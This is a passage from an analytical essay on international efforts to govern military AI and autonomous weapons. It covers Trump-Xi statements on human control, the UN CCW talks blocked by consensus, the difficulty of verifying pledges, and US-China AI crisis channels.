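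Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, telling a television interviewer that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are different rules, since a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

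United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons with 128 members. In 2023 these governments asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready to negotiate based on the draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

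The United States holds that the existing law of war is enough and that guidelines would be better than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey support this position, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Existing law does cover these weapons, which nobody at the talks disputes. But it deters commanders only if someone can prove what they knew, and opaque software makes that harder.

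The UN talks on AI weapons work by consensus, so any government can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the viewpoint of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft would have had governments "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments now have until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding.

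Regime type does not explain these positions well, since both democracies and autocracies resisted a treaty. The seven countries that proposed negotiations were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a leading military power. This supports the view that military interests matter more than regime type, although the evidence covers only what governments will sign, not how they will use their weapons.

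China has said for years that it favours restrictions, but it defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. For example, the weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched. A treaty on weapons would also not cover most of the delegation that the PLA's purchase requests suggest, because software that forecasts, plans or ranks options does not fire weapons.

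### Whether anyone could check

Governments can count missile silos from satellites and send inspectors to look at warheads, but they cannot check how many decisions an army leaves to its software, since an operator can change a setting as soon as inspectors leave. Even Perimeter, which had bunkers and command rockets, had been on duty for eight years before Blair published his account of it, following the collapse of the Soviet Union.

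Secrecy also makes a pledge lopsided. Let G be what a government gains by breaking it, L what it loses if others find out, and d the chance that they do. Breaking the pledge pays when

G > dL

Suppose, for illustration, that an open government has a 50 per cent chance of being caught if it breaks an agreement, and a closed government has a 10 per cent chance. To deter a violation, the loss from being caught would have to be twice the gain from breaking the agreement for the open government, and ten times the gain for the closed one. A democracy that signs the same agreement as a dictatorship may therefore bind itself more tightly than its rival.

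Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a ban on automated nuclear launch might be impossible to verify, but they still want a legally binding one that includes more nuclear powers. A formal public promise would increase the loss from being caught (L), even if the chance of detection (d) stays low. They also suggest that governments announce in advance that they will impose sanctions if their intelligence services find such a system. Spies and intercepted messages sometimes reveal secret programmes, so d is not zero. Their proposal that each state write the ban into its own law would add much less in a personalist regime.

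The promise would be most effective against the use of automation for blackmail. A ruler who wants a machine only for retaliation can keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did. But if he wants to frighten NATO away from Estonia, he has to announce that the machine exists. The announcement would break the promise even if he was bluffing, so nobody would need to inspect anything. Russia, the country in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, is the one least likely to sign.

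A ruler who wants to make every launch decision himself gives up nothing by signing the pledge, and it changes little. Rulers who fear a first strike are more likely to break it, so Schwartz and Horowitz also favour forces that could survive one. Such forces are probably a better safeguard than the pledge, but a ruler's enemies have little desire to make his forces harder to destroy.

Crisis channels need no verification. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that match almost word for word, except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence". These matching statements are firmer evidence of agreement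 than Bessent's interview. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, Beijing could say so through the channel and ground the other drones to show that it meant it.

A phone line between governments helps only if officials use it and the leader knows what happened. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An officer who needs Xi's permission to admit a mistake will also be slow to call. If The New York Times was right about Flight PS752, President Rouhani could not have explained the crash to a foreign president who called on 9 January 2020, because his own officers had not yet told him about the missiles.
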